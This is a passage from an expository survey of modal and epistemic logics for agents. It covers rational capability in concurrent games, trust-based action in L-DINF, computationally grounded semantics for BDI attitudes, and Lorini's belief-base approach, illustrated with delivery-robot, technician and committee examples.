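The robot makes the same choice and the same attempt whether or not the door has a lock, but the lock determines whether the attempt succeeds. Rao and Georgeff's logic also marks events as successes or failures, and one of its axioms makes agents attempt what they intend to do next, but the logic has no general principle about when an attempt succeeds.

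Separating the choice to try from the choice to succeed helps explain how Bratman's player can consistently choose to try for two targets while knowing that nobody can hit both. If choosing to act meant choosing to succeed, the player's chosen histories would have to contain both hits, and no history does.

The axioms still assume that an agent always tries what it has chosen to try. This assumption is false for a robot whose software freezes after it has decided to push the door but before it sends a command to its motors. The principle that choice leads to action then fails one step earlier than it did with the locked door.

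### What agents can do if they act on their preferences

What one agent can achieve often depends on what others do at the same time. In a concurrent game structure, all the agents choose an action at each moment, and their choices together determine the next state. A strategy specifies what an agent does after every possible course of events. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ means that the group C has strategies that guarantee φ from the next moment on, whatever everyone else does. KARO's ⟨α⟩φ provides no such guarantee against other agents' actions.

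*Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) adds preferences to these models. At each state, every agent ranks all the infinite courses of events that start there. One strategy dominates another if the agent strictly prefers its outcome whatever the others do. The paper introduces an operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗ, which means that a coalition C can guarantee something without any member using a dominated strategy.

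In their example, two vehicles reach an intersection, and each can move or wait. If both move at once, they collide. Each vehicle most prefers to cross, and prefers waiting forever to a collision. Li and colleagues point out that vehicle 1 has a rational strategy to avoid a collision at the next moment, but none that guarantees it will cross. Both results would hold even if strategies didn't have to be rational. Vehicle 1 can avoid an immediate collision by waiting, and no strategy guarantees that it will cross, because vehicle 2 might always make the same choice at the same time.

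Rationality makes a difference once vehicle 2 has crossed. In ATL, vehicle 1 can still guarantee that it never crosses, by waiting forever. But it prefers to cross, and moving now gets it across whatever vehicle 2 does, so waiting forever is dominated and vehicle 1 has no rational strategy for never crossing. Before vehicle 2 crosses, waiting forever isn't dominated, because each alternative does no better against at least one strategy of vehicle 2. Li and colleagues call this notion of rationality minimal, and it does allow a vehicle to wait forever at an empty intersection.

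Preferences may also change. Suppose that Joe now prefers to stay in the Mars training programme, but after the first day he will prefer to leave, whatever anyone else does. He now has a rational strategy for staying in the programme forever, but tomorrow he won't have one. Li and colleagues call preferences stable if they don't change in this way over time. With stable preferences, satisfiability for their extension of ATL is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL itself. The logic has no operator for intention, however, and an intention would matter in Joe's case, since tomorrow he would have to decide whether to keep to the plan he made today. It also has no operator for knowledge, so an agent at the keypad has a strategy for opening the door even if it doesn't know which strategy that is.

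### Limits set by cost and trust

In *Epistemic logics for modeling group dynamics of cooperative agents*, Costantini (2021) describes L-DINF, a logic for groups that share resources, which she developed with Andrea Formisano and Valentina Pitoni. Each agent has a budget, and drawing an inference uses some of it. The budget needed for a physical action is deducted when the agent infers "I do this now", so that agents don't start actions they lack the budget for. A group can draw an inference if at least one member is able to draw it and every member has enough budget to contribute an equal share.

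In Costantini's example, three friends with budgets of 11, 21 and 20 intend to renovate a cottage, sharing the costs equally. Buying the material costs 18 and repairing the roof costs 15, which leaves them with 0, 10 and 9. Replacing the carpet costs 3, and the first friend can't pay a share, but Costantini lets the second friend pay for it alone. Redecorating the walls costs 20, but the three have only 16 left between them, so the renovation fails.

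The four jobs cost 56 and the friends started with 52, so they could never have afforded the renovation. The logic uses cost to limit what agents do, but it didn't prevent the friends from intending the renovation, because Costantini treats intention informally, as something a designer supplies.

Costantini and Pitoni's *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2026) adds a formal condition for intention to the logic. It uses five levels of trust, from very low to very high. An evaluator assigns a level to each agent, and a separate authority sets thresholds for each action. An agent can do an action if it is technically capable of it, its role permits it, and it is trusted enough. A further rule determines whether the agent acts alone, the action is delegated to another agent, or the action is blocked.

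For example, suppose a sensor raises an alert that an attacker has compromised a computer. The junior analyst on the security team has medium trust, which is enough for isolating the computer to count as something the analyst can do. Acting alone requires very high trust, while the threshold for blocking the action is low. The analyst's trust is between these two thresholds, so the analyst must delegate. A senior colleague with very high trust then chooses a less disruptive action, restricting the computer's network access.

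This is a sensible way to control who acts, but the condition for intention is much less convincing. According to Costantini and Pitoni, an agent intends an action if and only if it is technically capable of the action and has enough trust. The models record costs and preferences, but this condition uses neither. If the analyst is capable of shutting down the mail server and has enough trust, the analyst intends to shut it down, even without wanting or deciding to. The undecided robot at the start of the day would intend to go to both the laboratory and the dock.

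The condition also makes intention depend on what other people think of the agent. If others' trust in a saboteur is below every threshold, the saboteur would intend nothing, even while cutting the cables. Costantini and Pitoni could change the condition without affecting the completeness theorem they carry over from the original logic, because that theorem doesn't cover formulas about intention. The rule for allowing, delegating and blocking actions already takes trust into account, so intention could again be what the agent has decided.

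## What it takes for a semantics to be computationally grounded

In the three-world model of the delivery robot, w₁ and w₂ were accessible by stipulation. Suppose instead that an engineer has the robot's code and a copy of its memory, and wants to know whether Bel *open* is true. The truth condition refers to the worlds accessible by belief, but the logic doesn't specify how to find those worlds from the code and memory. The same problem arises for Rao and Georgeff's goal worlds and Cohen and Levesque's chosen histories. A designer can still test whether a list of requirements is satisfiable, but model checking requires a model of the particular robot.

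In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000), Michael Wooldridge turned this objection into a requirement. He calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if one can give it "an interpretation in terms of some concrete computational model". Without such an interpretation, he argues, nobody can claim that the theory expresses properties of real multi-agent systems.

In practice, this means having a rule that turns a program into a model of the logic, including its accessibility relations. The temporal operators pose no difficulty, because F and G can be evaluated over the program's possible executions. The attitudes are harder, and for them the criterion can be read in two ways. The weaker reading requires only that the worlds be states or executions of a program, even if someone else chooses which of them are accessible. The stronger reading also requires the program to determine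 which are accessible. For knowledge, a single construction satisfies both readings, but a semantics for desires and intentions can satisfy the weaker one without satisfying the stronger.

The problem also affects people who check agents in practice. Alechina and Logan's *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* describes a case of model checking where the agent's architecture officially had a possible-worlds semantics for belief, but the researchers represented the agent's beliefs as a finite list of formulas.

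### Knowledge from local states

The standard grounded semantics for knowledge uses interpreted systems, which Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). Each agent has a local state, such as the contents of its memory. A global state is a tuple (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ), with one local state for the environment and one for each of the n agents. A run is an infinite sequence of global states representing one possible execution, and a point is a moment in a run. An interpreted system is a set of runs together with a record of which atomic sentences are true at each point.

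An agent knows φ at a point if and only if φ is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state. If φ is only about the present, checking the reachable global states (those that occur in some run) is enough.

Suppose the laboratory door has a controller that opens it in the morning, leaves it open and sends the robot a radio signal. When the robot receives the signal, it sends an acknowledgement. Either message can get lost. The controller stores two bits, one for whether the door is open and one for whether the acknowledgement has arrived. The robot stores one bit, for whether the signal has arrived. Three bits have eight combinations, but only four are reachable, because the signal never arrives before the door opens and the acknowledgement never arrives before the signal.

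| Global state | Controller's bits | Robot's bit | Robot knows *open* | Controller knows that the robot knows *open* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 00 | 0 | No | No |
| g₂ | 10 | 0 | No | No |
| g₃ | 10 | 1 | Yes | No |
| g₄ | 11 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

In g₃, the robot's bit is 1. The reachable states with that bit are g₃ and g₄, and the door is open in both, so the robot knows that the door is open. The controller's bits are 10 in both g₃ and g₂, and in g₂ the robot doesn't know that the door is open. So in g₃ the controller doesn't know that the robot knows. In g₄ the controller does know this, because no other reachable state has the bits 11. But the robot can't tell g₄ from g₃, so even in g₄ it doesn't know that its acknowledgement arrived.

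The program determines all of this. If a fault sometimes makes the controller send the signal while the door is shut, the combination of 00 for the controller and 1 for the robot also becomes reachable. A robot whose bit is 1 then no longer knows that the door is open, even though its memory is the same as before.

Having the same local state is a reflexive, transitive and Euclidean relation, so knowledge obeys S5. Anything known in S5 is true, so this kind of knowledge cannot represent the robot's mistaken belief about the laboratory door.

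Alechina and Logan think interpreted systems are a roundabout way to ground even knowledge. An agent's memory should determine what it knows, but applying the definition requires checking every global state that contains the same memory. Under the definition, agents also know things they have no means of representing. Suppose the robot always enters the laboratory one moment after the acknowledgement reaches the controller, and then stays there. A controller with the bits 11 then "knows" that the robot will be inside at the next moment, although neither bit is about the robot's location.

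This is a good reason not to read K as a description of what the controller has worked out. But interpreted systems still meet Wooldridge's criterion, because the program determines what each agent knows. They describe the information that a local state carries, while Alechina and Logan want a logic of what the agent represents.

### Why the same relation doesn't yield goals

Defining goals with the same relation would make them identical to knowledge, because the robot would have φ as a goal exactly when φ is true at every point where it has the same local state. While the robot knew it was carrying the parcel, it would have the goal that the parcel be undelivered.

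Goals need a different relation to the world than information does, and the robot's local states don't provide one. The bit for the signal carries information about the door because the door is open in every reachable state where the bit is 1, which anyone can check by listing the states. Wanting something doesn't correlate with the thing wanted in this way. Suppose the robot stores a bit for its destination, with 1 for the laboratory and 0 for the dock. When this bit is 1, the robot usually isn't in the laboratory yet. The same could be true of a bit that records which of the two places it last left. The first bit represents a destination because the program steers the robot towards the place the bit stands for.

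Defining goals by what the program always brings about uses only the program, but it gets side effects and failures wrong. On this definition, φ is a goal if the program brings φ about in every run that continues from the robot's present local state. The robot runs down its battery in all of these runs, so a lower charge would be one of its goals. And if the door might stay locked all day, then in some runs the robot never delivers the parcel, so delivering it wouldn't be a goal even while the robot was trying to.

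### Attitudes as sets of runs

In *The interpreted system model of knowledge, belief, desire and intention*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2006) represent each of the four attitudes by a set of runs. They call the model computationally grounded because one can associate it with a program and understand formulas about attitudes as properties of the program's computations. Su, Sattar and colleagues had worked out the construction for belief, desire and intention a year earlier, in *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents*.

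In the 2005 version, an agent's mental state consists of three sets of runs:

- B contains the runs that the agent considers possible.
- D contains the runs that it desires. Each of them must also be in B.
- I contains the runs in which it acts as it intends. They needn't be in B or D, because acting on an intention can fail to achieve the goal or lead to something the agent thought impossible.

The runs in B, D and I must all be runs that the system can produce. The agent desires φ at a point if φ is true at every point on a run in D where the agent has the same local state. The conditions for belief and intention are the same, with B and I in place of D. Since the actual run doesn't have to be in B, the agent can have false beliefs.

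In Su and colleagues' example, a robot cleans a room that is either dirty or clean and, once clean, stays clean. B contains the runs where the room starts out dirty. D contains only runs from B in which the room becomes clean at some point. I contains the run where a dirty room is clean at the next moment and the run where the room is clean from the start, so the robot intends to clean immediately.

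The program supplies the runs and determines which points the robot can tell apart, but it doesn't determine D or I. For one of two cleaning robots with identical code, a designer could let D contain only runs where the room becomes clean, and for the other, only the run where it stays dirty forever. Both choices satisfy every condition in the model, so the robots would have opposite desires despite having the same program. A computer can't check the designer's choice of sets, only formulas about them once they are chosen.

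To make the sets finite enough for a computer, Su and colleagues describe each one by a small program with an initial condition and a transition relation, which may only be stricter than those of the whole system. The designer therefore writes three extra programs for each agent. The format also restricts what the agent can desire, because a transition relation only allows or forbids single steps. If the one for D allows a step from a dirty room to a dirty room, the room can stay dirty forever, and if it forbids that step, a dirty room must be clean at the next moment. So no such program can express a robot's desire for the room to be clean eventually, no matter when. The designer would have to add a counter and a deadline, or a separate condition that rules out endless delay.

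Unexpected events cause a further problem. Suppose the delivery robot sees the burst pipe, and no run in its D contains one. Then no point on a desired run matches its local state, so by the box rule the robot desires everything. Su and colleagues recognize that an agent's attitudes can become inconsistent in this way, so they give each agent several belief, desire and intention sets, with each kind in a fixed order. The agent uses the first belief set that fits what it observes. It then uses the first desire set that lies within this belief set and contains a run that both fits what it observes and belongs to one of the intention sets. A designer could put the runs with a delivery first and the runs that end at the dock second, and after the pipe bursts, the robot would want to go to the dock. This is sensible, but the designer must also stipulate the ranking.

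The operators also express less about motivation than their names suggest. Because D is part of B, the agent desires everything it believes, as in the sunset example for Cohen and Levesque's choice operator. Su and colleagues read the desire formula as "the agent's goal implies that φ holds", and the intention formula as "φ holds if the agent acts on its intention". On that reading the formulas are also true of side effects, and the model can't distinguish these from what the agent is trying to achieve.

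Su, Sattar and colleagues (2007), in *A Modal Logic for Beliefs and Pro Attitudes*, go further towards defining what the agent wants by its program. They derive a neighbourhood semantics from probabilistic programming with utilities. If a robot's code assigns numerical utilities to outcomes and compares them, an engineer can look them up, but if the robot works in some other way, the designer would have to invent them.

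### Attitudes read off an agent's memory

Many agent programs already have components named after mental states. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes BDI as a philosophy, a logic and a way of building software. In the software, beliefs, desires and intentions, or their equivalents, are the agent's main data structures, and pursuing an intention typically means that the agent has selected a plan to execute.

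This suggests a much more direct semantics. Suppose the delivery robot stores a list of facts that includes *open*, a queue of requests that includes one to be at the dock, and a list of plans in progress that includes a half-completed plan for *delivered*. We can then define the robot as believing that the door is open, desiring to be at the dock and intending to deliver the parcel. KARO's agenda works like this for commitments, but KARO still uses an accessibility relation for desire.

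Bordini and Moreira gave similar definitions for agents written in AgentSpeak. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) builds on them to define what messages between such agents mean. Because the definitions refer to the agent's actual data, one can determine how an AgentSpeak agent will interpret a particular message when it arrives. Cohen and Levesque's definitions were also meant as groundwork for a theory of speech acts, but they give no way to find a program's intentions.

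Some agents have no list of beliefs. A simple robot may have only a rule that makes it turn right when a sensor on its left detects something close by. To cover such agents, Alechina and Logan treat memory as a finite number of locations, each holding one of finitely many values. A fixed translation turns these values into beliefs. For example, it can turn a value of 20 in a temperature sensor's location into the belief that it is 20°C outside, or any value above 20 into the belief that it is warm. An agent may believe both *p* and ¬*p* if two of its sensors give conflicting readings, and it may have no belief about the temperature if its sensor has failed.

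The agent believes *p* if *p* is among the formulas that the translation produces from its present memory. No closure principle follows from this, so the agent isn't logically omniscient, and KD45 doesn't follow either. Fagin and colleagues considered the lack of interesting properties a drawback of defining knowledge by a list of formulas. Alechina and Logan consider it an advantage, because the logic of an agent's beliefs should depend on what its program can infer. If the robot only looks up facts in a database, the logic shouldn't entail that it believes their consequences.

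Alechina and Logan argue that the language needs attitude operators to show the connection between an agent's beliefs and its goals. With operators for both, one can state the general requirement that an agent never has as a goal something it already believes. A designer could instead use an ordinary logic of programs, with an atomic sentence *u*₁ for "the robot believes *p*" and another, *u*₂, for "the robot has *p* as a goal", but nothing in the form of these sentences would show that both are about *p*.

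They propose to treat goals in the same way, with another translation from the agent's memory. This grounds goals much better than Su and colleagues' sets do, because once the designer has fixed the translation for a type of robot, two robots of that type with the same memory have the same goals. But the translation is still a stipulation, and it is harder to test for goals than for beliefs. To test beliefs, an engineer can compare the sensor's values with a thermometer. If a designer translated the bit for the robot's last location into a goal, the semantics would allow it, and comparing the bit with the robot's location would not reveal the error. An engineer would have to change the bit and see whether the robot changes course.

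### Attitudes computed from stored formulas

A list of formulas supports few inferences from one attitude to another. An accessibility relation supports such inferences, but it is usually just assumed. One can instead store the formulas and compute the relation from them, so that the accessible states are those where all the agent's stored formulas are true. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses belief bases to interpret both epistemic and motivational attitudes.

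In this approach, the formulas a robot stores determine which states are accessible to it, so the designer doesn't choose the accessibility relation for each robot. The designer still decides which formulas a robot stores and what their atomic sentences stand for. For an AgentSpeak program with a database of facts, most of that work is already done. For the robot with only a sensor and a rule for turning, someone has to write the formulas first, so Alechina and Logan's translation is needed again. For motivational attitudes, the designer must also decide which part of the stored information represents what the robot finds good or bad.

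### Logics and software that grew apart

In 1995, Rao and Georgeff complained that formal theories of rational agents and actual implementations had developed in parallel "with little or no connection between them". Herzig, Lorini and colleagues made the same complaint in *BDI logics for BDI architectures* (2017), writing that the practical and formal approaches had evolved separately without influencing each other. They add that few logics deal with contradictory desires or with how agents revise their intentions, and that there is no agreed logical account of intention. They also find little work on how intention interacts with action, planning and belief revision. They recommend connecting research on intention with the fields that already study these subjects.

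Bordini and Moreira had used principles from BDI logic to examine AgentSpeak more than a decade earlier, so "neither" is a little too strong. But they fitted their definitions to an existing language, and their work didn't show how to find a program's accessibility relations for the logics of Rao and Georgeff or Cohen and Levesque.

Later work has narrowed the gap from both sides. De Lima and colleagues start from logic and replace its unexplained relations with something a program could store. Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE*, starts from BDI agents and gives a grounded model of how they revise their intentions. Its semantics consists of constraints and preferences on the possible future executions of an agent's plans, so the possible futures come from plans the agent already has.

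Computationally grounded semantics are still the exception. Cao's logic and Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, both from 2025, take as given the sets of states or worlds that interpret intention. The 2025 survey describes the reasoning of BDI software as conforming to BDI logic, which overstates the match when the software contains nothing that corresponds to an accessibility relation. A program can satisfy some of the axioms, but this must be established for each language.

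Researchers seem no closer to agreeing on an account of intention than they were in 2017. Costantini and Pitoni's trusted analyst intends to shut down the mail server without ever having thought of it. Under Khaitovich and Özgün's definition, the analyst could intend the shutdown only if it belonged to the problem the analyst is solving. A grounded semantics can make either definition checkable, but it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

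## Beliefs computed from what an agent stores

Emiliano Lorini developed the method of computing accessibility from stored formulas in a series of papers on belief from 2018 to 2020. *In Praise of Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) distinguishes two notions of belief, as Levesque had done in 1984. An agent explicitly believes the formulas stored in its belief base and implicitly believes what follows from them.

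### States made of belief bases

For agents 1 to n, a state is a tuple (B₁, …, Bₙ, V). Each Bᵢ is the belief base of agent i, and V is the set of atomic sentences that are true. The formulas in a base can contain atomic sentences, "not", "and", "if … then", and the explicit belief operator △ᵢ. A model consists of an actual state and a context U, which is the set of states against which formulas are evaluated. The main definitions are:

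- △ᵢα is true at a state if and only if α is in Bᵢ there.
- A state S′ is accessible to agent i from S if and only if every formula in i's base at S is true at S′.
- □ᵢφ ("i implicitly believes φ") is true at S if and only if φ is true at every state in U that is accessible to i from S.

A base can't contain □ because that would make the definitions circular. The truth of □ᵢφ depends on which states are accessible, and accessibility depends on the bases. △ᵢα avoids this circularity because its truth depends only on whether α is in agent i's base.

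*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) contrasts this approach, in which an agent's local state is a concrete belief base, with interpreted systems, which leave the local state abstract. The two also define accessibility differently. In an interpreted system, the accessible states are those where the agent has the same memory, so the actual state is always accessible. With a belief base, they are the states where everything the agent has stored is true, so an agent with a false formula in its base has a false belief.

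### A robot and a technician

Let agent 1 be the delivery robot and agent 2 a laboratory technician. There are two atomic sentences, *open* (the laboratory door is open) and *staffed* (someone is there to take the parcel). The technician has shut the door, gone home and sent the robot a message, which got lost. The actual state is:

- B₁ = {*open*, *open* → *staffed*}
- B₂ = {¬*open*, △₁¬*open*}
- V = ∅, so both atomic sentences are false.

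We assume for now that the context contains every possible state. We find out what the robot implicitly believes by checking its two stored formulas against each combination of facts.

| *open* | *staffed* | *open* → *staffed* | Accessible to the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Yes |
| true | false | false | No |
| false | true | true | No |
| false | false | true | No |

In every accessible state, *staffed* is true, so □₁*staffed* is true. But *staffed* isn't in the robot's base, so △₁*staffed* is false. The robot implicitly but not explicitly believes that someone is there. The belief is false, because the actual state is in the last row of the table.

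The technician has a false belief about the robot. △₂△₁¬*open* is true because △₁¬*open* is in B₂, but △₁¬*open* is false because ¬*open* isn't in B₁. The technician also has a false implicit belief. In every state accessible to the technician, the robot's base contains ¬*open*, so from there the robot can access only states where the door is shut. The technician therefore implicitly believes that the robot implicitly believes the door is shut, although the robot implicitly believes that it is open.

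It doesn't follow that the technician believes the robot doesn't believe *open*, because the context contains states that are accessible to the technician and in which the robot's base is {*open*, ¬*open*}. To exclude these states, we have to restrict the context.

### What the context does

The context represents the agents' common ground, the information they commonly believe. In *Epistemic Actions*, Lorini, Perrotin and Schwarzentruber say it excludes states that break the "laws of the domain", such as a state where 1 + 1 is both 2 and 3. In *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, Lorini (2019) describes an agent's base as its private information and the common ground as public information. An agent's implicit beliefs follow from the two together.

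The difference between private and public matters when agents reason about each other. Suppose the robot's base is just {*open*} and the technician's is {△₁*open*}. If the rule *open* → *staffed* is true in every state in the context, the robot implicitly believes *staffed*, and the technician implicitly believes that the robot does. If the rule is in the robot's base instead, the robot still implicitly believes *staffed*, but the technician no longer implicitly believes that the robot does, because in some of the states accessible to the technician, the robot stores *open* without the rule.

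In Lorini's 2018 version, common ground can be false because the actual state doesn't have to belong to the context. The agents can share the rule even on a day when the door is open and the laboratory is empty. De Lima and colleagues require the actual state to be in the context. They point out that this doesn't change which formulas are valid, meaning true in every model, but it does prevent the common ground from being false in any model.

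The context also limits how far the semantics is grounded, because the robot's memory determines which states in the context are accessible to it, but somebody still has to choose the context. De Lima and colleagues generate the context by giving each agent i a vocabulary Γᵢ, the set of formulas that it could store. The context then contains every state where each agent's base is a subset of its vocabulary. Suppose the robot's vocabulary is {*open*, ¬*open*, *open* → *staffed*} and the technician's is {¬*open*, △₁¬*open*}. The robot has 8 possible bases, the technician has 4, and there are 4 combinations of facts, so the designer specifies 128 states by writing down only five formulas.

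The designer should still check that the vocabularies are compatible. If ¬*open* were missing from the robot's vocabulary, no state in the context would make △₁¬*open* true. A technician with △₁¬*open* in their base would then have no accessible states and would implicitly believe everything.

A vocabulary also can't express a law of the domain, because the context it generates includes every combination of facts. The agents have to store the law themselves. For the technician to believe that the robot believes the law, the technician has to store a formula like △₁(*open* → *staffed*), and the robot needs a longer formula to believe that the technician believes this. A finite vocabulary contains such formulas for only finitely many levels, while restricting the context covers every level.

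### Introspection and true belief

In the basic semantics, the robot can implicitly believe something without implicitly believing that it believes it. □₁*open* is true, but □₁□₁*open* is false when the context contains every state. This is because the robot's base contains no formulas about what the robot stores, so the accessible states include some where its base is empty.

De Lima and colleagues describe a simple way to add introspection by counting a state as accessible to an agent only if the agent has the same base there. Suppose that S′ is accessible from S, and S″ from S′. The agent then has the same base in all three states, and the formulas in that base are true at S″, so S″ is accessible from S. The relation is therefore transitive, which yields axiom 4 (an agent that believes φ believes that it does). A similar argument shows that it is Euclidean, which yields axiom 5 (an agent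 that doesn't believe φ believes that it doesn't). Explicit belief still lacks introspection, because a robot that stores *open* needn't store △₁*open*.

The extra condition has a side effect on agents that are wrong about their own beliefs. Suppose the robot's base is {*open*, ¬△₁*open*}. In the basic semantics, this is an ordinary mistake, since the robot can have a different base in an accessible state. With the extra condition, *open* is in the robot's base in every accessible state, so ¬△₁*open* can't be true in any of them. No state is therefore accessible, and the robot implicitly believes everything.

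*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) leaves introspection out of the basic logic because logicians disagree about it. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the modern logic of knowledge and belief, accepted axiom 4 but rejected axiom 5, and others have argued against both. The longer 2020 version, *Rethinking epistemic logic with belief bases*, adds variants with introspection for explicit belief, implicit belief or both.

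To model true belief, Lorini's 2019 paper restricts the context to states where every formula in every agent's base is true, and requires the actual state to be one of them. Every state in the context is then accessible from itself, which gives axiom T (what the agent believes is true). The restriction excludes the example above, where the robot stores *open* and the door is shut. It also lets an agent draw conclusions from other agents' beliefs. A technician whose base is {△₁*open*} now implicitly believes *open*, because the door is open in every state of the context where the robot stores *open*.

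Lorini treats "true belief" and "knowledge" as synonyms, which most philosophers would dispute. A robot with a sensor stuck on *open* has a true belief whenever the door is open, but it hardly knows that the door is open. The restriction is more demanding than this terminology suggests, because it applies to every state in the context. If the designer includes states where the door is shut, making the sensor wrong, the restriction fails and the robot doesn't count as knowing anything.

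### How much logical omniscience remains

Explicit belief isn't closed under logical consequence. The robot stores *open* and *open* → *staffed* but not *staffed*. Explicit belief isn't closed under conjunction or logical equivalence either, so an agent can explicitly believe *open* ∧ *staffed* but not *staffed* ∧ *open*. This is accurate for a program that looks up formulas symbol by symbol, but too strict for one that ignores the order of conjuncts. A designer can account for such a program by writing every formula in a standard form.

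Implicit belief is as omniscient as belief in the earlier logics. The robot with two hundred parcels to deliver still implicitly believes the right answer about its schedule. But the logic no longer implies that the robot has worked out that answer, because the robot explicitly believes it only after adding it to its base.

Whatever an agent explicitly believes, it also implicitly believes (△ᵢα → □ᵢα). An agent with an inconsistent base implicitly believes every formula. Suppose one of the robot's sensors reports that the door is open and another that it is shut, so its base is {*open*, ¬*open*}. No state makes both formulas true, so no state is accessible, and the robot implicitly believes, for example, that the building is on fire. Its explicit beliefs are still just the two sensor reports. The same happens when a base is consistent in itself but not with the context, as {*open*, ¬*staffed*}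 is when the rule *open* → *staffed* is common ground.

Lorini's 2018 logic excludes such cases by requiring that, from the actual state and from every state in the context, each agent can access at least one state in the context. This yields axiom D, that no agent implicitly believes both φ and ¬φ. A context fails this requirement if it contains every state where some rule about the door is true, because in some of those states an agent stores a contradiction. Lorini's example of two agents with a shared rule has a context of this kind, so it illustrates the general semantics but not the logic with axiom D.

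### Konolige's rules and Fagin and Halpern's awareness

The semantics can describe an agent as believing only what it has stored or everything that follows from it. Kurt Konolige's *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986) also allows for something in between. In this model, an agent has a base and a possibly incomplete set of inference rules, and it believes whatever it can derive from the base with these rules. The robot believes *staffed* if it has the rule for inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ, but not if its only rule is to split up conjunctions.

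If the agent has no rules, it believes only what is in its base, as with explicit belief. A complete set of rules makes it believe everything that follows from the base, as with implicit belief when the context contains every state. Konolige's model is therefore better at describing a program with a weak inference engine. It still does not account for how long inferences take, since a conclusion that needs a million steps counts as a belief from the start. Other logics address this by making each inference take time.

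Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness (1987) defines explicit belief in terms of implicit belief, the reverse of Lorini's approach. It starts with an accessibility relation, which determines the agent's implicit beliefs, and a set of formulas the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly believes φ if it implicitly believes φ and is aware of φ. To describe the robot, a designer would leave *staffed* out of its awareness set. This gives the correct result, but the designer has to stipulate both the relation and the set, whereas Lorini's semantics computes the relation from the base and doesn't need the set.

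Lorini also objects that "awareness" is ambiguous. Fagin and Halpern themselves say that it has several interpretations, one of which is that the agent can compute within a certain time whether a formula is true.

Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, remove some of the ambiguity by computing awareness from the base as well. An agent is aware of a formula if every atomic sentence in it occurs somewhere in the agent's base. By this definition, the robot is aware of *staffed*, which occurs in its rule about the door. It also implicitly believes *staffed*, but it doesn't explicitly believe it because it hasn't drawn the conclusion. Explicit belief therefore can't be implicit belief plus this kind of awareness.

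The definition makes awareness very easy to acquire. If the robot stores "the building is on fire or it isn't", it becomes aware of fires without learning anything about the building.

### Equivalence with accessibility models

Lorini proves that the 2018 logic is complete and decidable by relating belief bases to models with worlds and an accessibility relation. In one class of models, each world has a list of explicit beliefs for each agent, and the accessible worlds are exactly those where everything on the list is true. In a looser class, the accessible worlds may be only some of those worlds. The looser class is useful because the axioms describe it directly. The axiom △ᵢα → □ᵢα requires explicit beliefs to be true in every accessible world, but doesn't require every world where they are true to be accessible.

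The proof then shows that the two classes satisfy the same formulas:

1. If a formula is true somewhere in a looser model, it is also true somewhere in a finite one. If the formula has n subformulas, 2ⁿ worlds are enough.
2. For each agent and each world of the finite model, the proof picks a new atomic sentence and makes it true at exactly the worlds accessible to the agent from there. It adds this sentence to the agent's list, so that the list now fits the accessible worlds exactly.
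3. Each world of the new model becomes a state, with the agents' lists as their bases.

The axioms are complete for belief bases, and an algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable by searching finitely many finite models. Lorini also translates the logic into Fagin and Halpern's, which shows that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can therefore decide satisfiability using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, though it may take a very long time.

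Lorini's 2019 paper shows that the valid formulas with □ but not △ are the same as in ordinary accessibility models. It also shows that when the belief bases are correct, these valid formulas are the same as in reflexive models. Computing the accessibility relation from belief bases therefore neither adds nor removes laws of implicit belief.

The new atomic sentence in step 2 means "this is one of the worlds that the agent considers possible", so adding it to the base just stores the stipulated relation as a formula. The result therefore doesn't show that every accessibility model describes a program somebody might write. The semantics is grounded only if the program really stores the formulas in the base.

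### Weighted bases and groups

A robot with conflicting sensors still has useful information, particularly if one sensor is more reliable. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) therefore give each formula in a base a weight, which is a natural number or infinity. The implausibility of a state is the total weight of the stored formulas that are false at that state. The formula □ᵏφ is true if φ is true at every state in the context whose implausibility is at most k, so the agent could lose any information with a total weight of up to k and still infer φ.

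Suppose the robot stores *open* with weight 3 and ¬*open* with weight 1. States where the door is open have implausibility 1, and states where it is shut have implausibility 3. No state has implausibility 0, so □⁰φ is true for every φ, as in the original semantics. But □¹*open* and □²*open* are true while □¹¬*open* is false, so the robot can sensibly act as if the door is open.

The same definition works for a group, whose weight for a formula is the sum of its members' weights. This yields a graded form of distributed belief, which is what a group could infer by pooling its information. In Lorini and Rozplokhas's example, a committee has to decide whether a research project is fundable. All four members believe the project is fundable if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Ann believes the idea is innovative, but Cath believes it isn't. Bob believes the team is strong,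 but John believes it isn't.

Let each member give the shared rule a weight of 5, and let Ann's opinion have weight 3, Bob's 4, and Cath's and John's 2 each. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

| Group | Conclusion | Highest k for which □ᵏ holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Fundable | 2 |
| Cath and John | Not fundable | 3 |

Cath and John are each less confident than Ann or Bob, but together they hold their conclusion more firmly. The project fails if either Cath's or John's objection is right, so overturning their conclusion means removing both objections, whereas Ann and Bob's conclusion is overturned if Ann alone is wrong.

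The whole committee is inconsistent. Every state has an implausibility of at least 4, and Lorini and Rozplokhas use this minimum to measure the disagreement within a group. The states with an implausibility of exactly 4 are those where the idea is innovative, the team is strong and the project is fundable. So at k = 4 the committee as a whole believes that the project is fundable and doesn't believe the opposite, even though Cath and John hold their view more firmly than Ann and Bob hold theirs.

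Satisfiability is still PSPACE-complete for this logic. It can be harder for common belief, where everyone believes something, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Lorini and Rapion (2022) show in *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes* that satisfiability is in PSPACE for explicit common belief but EXPTIME-hard for implicit common belief.

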